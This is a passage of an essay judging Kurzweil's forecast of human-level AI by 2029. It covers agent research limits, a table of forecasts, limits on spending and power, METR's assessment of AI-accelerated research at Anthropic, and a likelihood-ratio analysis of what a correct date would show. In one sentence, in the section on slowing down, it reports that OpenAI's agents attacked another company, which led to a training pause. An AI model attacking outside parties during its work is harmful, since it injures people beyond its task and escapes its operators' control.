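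AI does less well at research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which, under human direction, completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, educated people carry out such research, so by the definition Kurzweil sent to Marcus, AI had not reached AGI by late 2026.

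*Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) summarises an April interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named several remaining problems. Today's models don't keep learning from new experience as people do. They lose track of information during long tasks, and they make basic logical mistakes even though they can solve hard mathematical problems. These weaknesses matter most in long, loosely defined work, which benchmarks tend to leave out.

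Kurzweil's strictest wording, which calls for a machine that is an expert in every field at once, requires everything in the e-mail definition and much more. To check whether a machine meets it, specialists in each field would have to compare the machine with their best colleagues, and it would fail if it were clearly worse in even one field.

His 1999 forecast about re-creating a scanned brain is the furthest from coming true. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many, or 19 doublings. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his claim that databases of brain scans double in size about once a year. At that rate, a complete human diagram would take until about 2043, and the diagram alone would not be enough to run the brain's processes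 on a computer.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Current forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they refer to different events. Lee compares three of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) and objects that the latest State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Nobody will be able to score that forecast fairly. The table also includes dates from Metaculus, Hassabis, a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, and the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

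| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a Turing test and several set tasks | August 2028 |
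| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | April 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI also assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

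The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80 per cent. If we treat the two medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent, and the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving is later than 2050.

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. The two July dates from Metaculus are four years apart, and the definition behind the later one includes a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Kurzweil's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so it has no such requirement. The effect was even larger in an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2023. Researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The two events are nearly the same,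 so most of this 69-year gap must come from how people responded to the wording.

But definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would meet nearly all of the panel's definition, except its limit on cost. Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance that such AI will arrive before 2028, more than twenty years before the panel's date. The two groups therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the evidence that changed the AI Futures forecast, but a few months of news would have to move its median by more than twenty years to close the gap.

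The panel may be too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Like the earlier forecasts of test scores, this comparison covers only one period of rapid growth.

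Forecasts at the early end of the range have been unstable. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and ten months later he said 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project's original scenario reached AGI in 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in April that the group had moved that date to between 2029 and 2032 after finding slower progress than expected. In November the group returned to 2027 as its date for a superhuman AI researcher. Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but changes of several years within months mean that even well-informed people cannot yet distinguish between arrival in 2027 and in 2032 with much confidence.

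### What could slow AI down

Companies have increased the computation they use partly by spending far more money, and they can't keep raising their spending at the current rate for long. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, roughly an eighth of American economic output.

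If spending stopped growing, progress in AI would have to come from cheaper chips and better programs. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, which means it grows to about 1.5 times as much each year. With 77 per cent more spending, total computing would grow to 1.5 × 1.77 ≈ 2.7 times as much in a year, compared with 1.5 times if spending stayed flat. These figures are rough, because not all the money goes on AI chips.

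Companies also can't build power stations and chip factories immediately, however much they spend. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres puts the largest at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies can find a few more sites of this size quickly, but power lines and chip factories take years to build. A shortage of either could therefore stop the growth in computing before investors run out of money.

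People may also decide to slow down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents had attacked another company, as Axios reported in August. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. A pause of a few weeks pushes back a forecast date by about as long, but a long industry-wide pause could push it back by years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown that September. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, an assumption that cannot be tested by extrapolating past progress.

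### What could speed AI up

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems now help to build their successors. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not rule out a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

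METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. So a forecaster with perfect figures for the price of computing would have seen no sign of the acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid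 Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

The acceleration is also hard for outsiders to see, because some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. Trends in public models may therefore lag behind what companies already have.

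At double the old pace, the three years left before the end of 2029 would bring roughly six years' worth of progress. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace would give about four to nine years' worth. The pace could rise further if better models speed up research more, or fall if the easy improvements run out. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it said it was not confident of this.

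The finding surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of this by November. They moved their forecast to 2027 mainly because of METR's report, and say their new modelling is preliminary and may contain errors. The forecast is worth taking seriously, but much of it depends on one company's estimate.

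### What arrival in 2029 would prove

If everyone agrees in 2029 that AI can do any cognitive task an educated human can, Kurzweil will have named the right year thirty years ahead. Whether his method deserves the credit will depend partly on how AI reached that level.

Kurzweil expected researchers to reach human-level AI by copying the design of the brain, and he gave that as the reason for his forecast when Kapor bet against him. Companies have instead trained language models on huge collections of text, which is closer to the other route he described in 2001, having computers read the world's books.

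His hardware date was for a computer costing $1,000, and such a machine could not have trained even an early large language model. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. By Kurzweil's own figure, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, so the training would have taken

(3 × 10²³) / (1.35 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁹ seconds

which is about 70 years. Companies did it much sooner by using thousands of expensive chips at once. Cheap computing was still essential, since nobody could have afforded those chips at the prices of 1999. But in the figures above, higher spending added more computing in 2026 than lower prices did, and Kurzweil's graph contains nothing about how much companies would decide to spend.

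Even if the route had matched his account, one correct date would be limited evidence. A likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the chance of the result if the method works, divided by the chance of the same result if it doesn't. Suppose that arrival in 2028, 2029 or 2030 counts as a hit, that a method that works would hit 60 per cent of the time, and that a guess could be for any year in the fifty after 1999. The guess then has a chance of 3/50, or 6 per cent, and the ratio is

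0.60 / 0.06 = 10

Someone who initially gave the method a 20 per cent chance of working (odds of 1 to 4) should now give it a 71 per cent chance (odds of 10 to 4). But this assumes that we picked this forecaster before knowing who would be right.

Now suppose that twenty people published dates and that we hear only about the one who was right. All we have really learned is that at least one of the twenty hit. If all of them were guessing, the chance of that is 1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.71. If one had a method that works and the other nineteen were guessing, it is 1 − 0.40 × 0.94¹⁹ ≈ 0.88. The ratio is

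0.88 / 0.71 ≈ 1.2

and the 20 per cent rises only to about 24. With the 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala collected, at least one hit would be almost certain either way, and hearing of it would tell us practically nothing.

Kurzweil's case falls between these examples. He was well known for the date long before anyone could check it and has never moved it, so we would not be picking him entirely with hindsight. But other people extended similar trends to different dates, and their misses count against the method too. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, quotes Moravec in 1988 as confident that exponential growth would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The site collects only failures and open forecasts, so we can't use it to estimate how often such forecasts succeed, but a fair count would have to include Moravec's.

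Kurzweil's several definitions also give him more chances to be right, so the guesser's chance of success should include every milestone that would have counted. If including them raises that chance from 6 to 15 per cent, the ratio for a forecaster picked in advance falls from 10 to 4.

A miss would also be evidence. With the original numbers, a method that works misses 40 per cent of the time and a guess misses 94 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 0.43. The person who began at 20 per cent should then drop to about 10 per cent.
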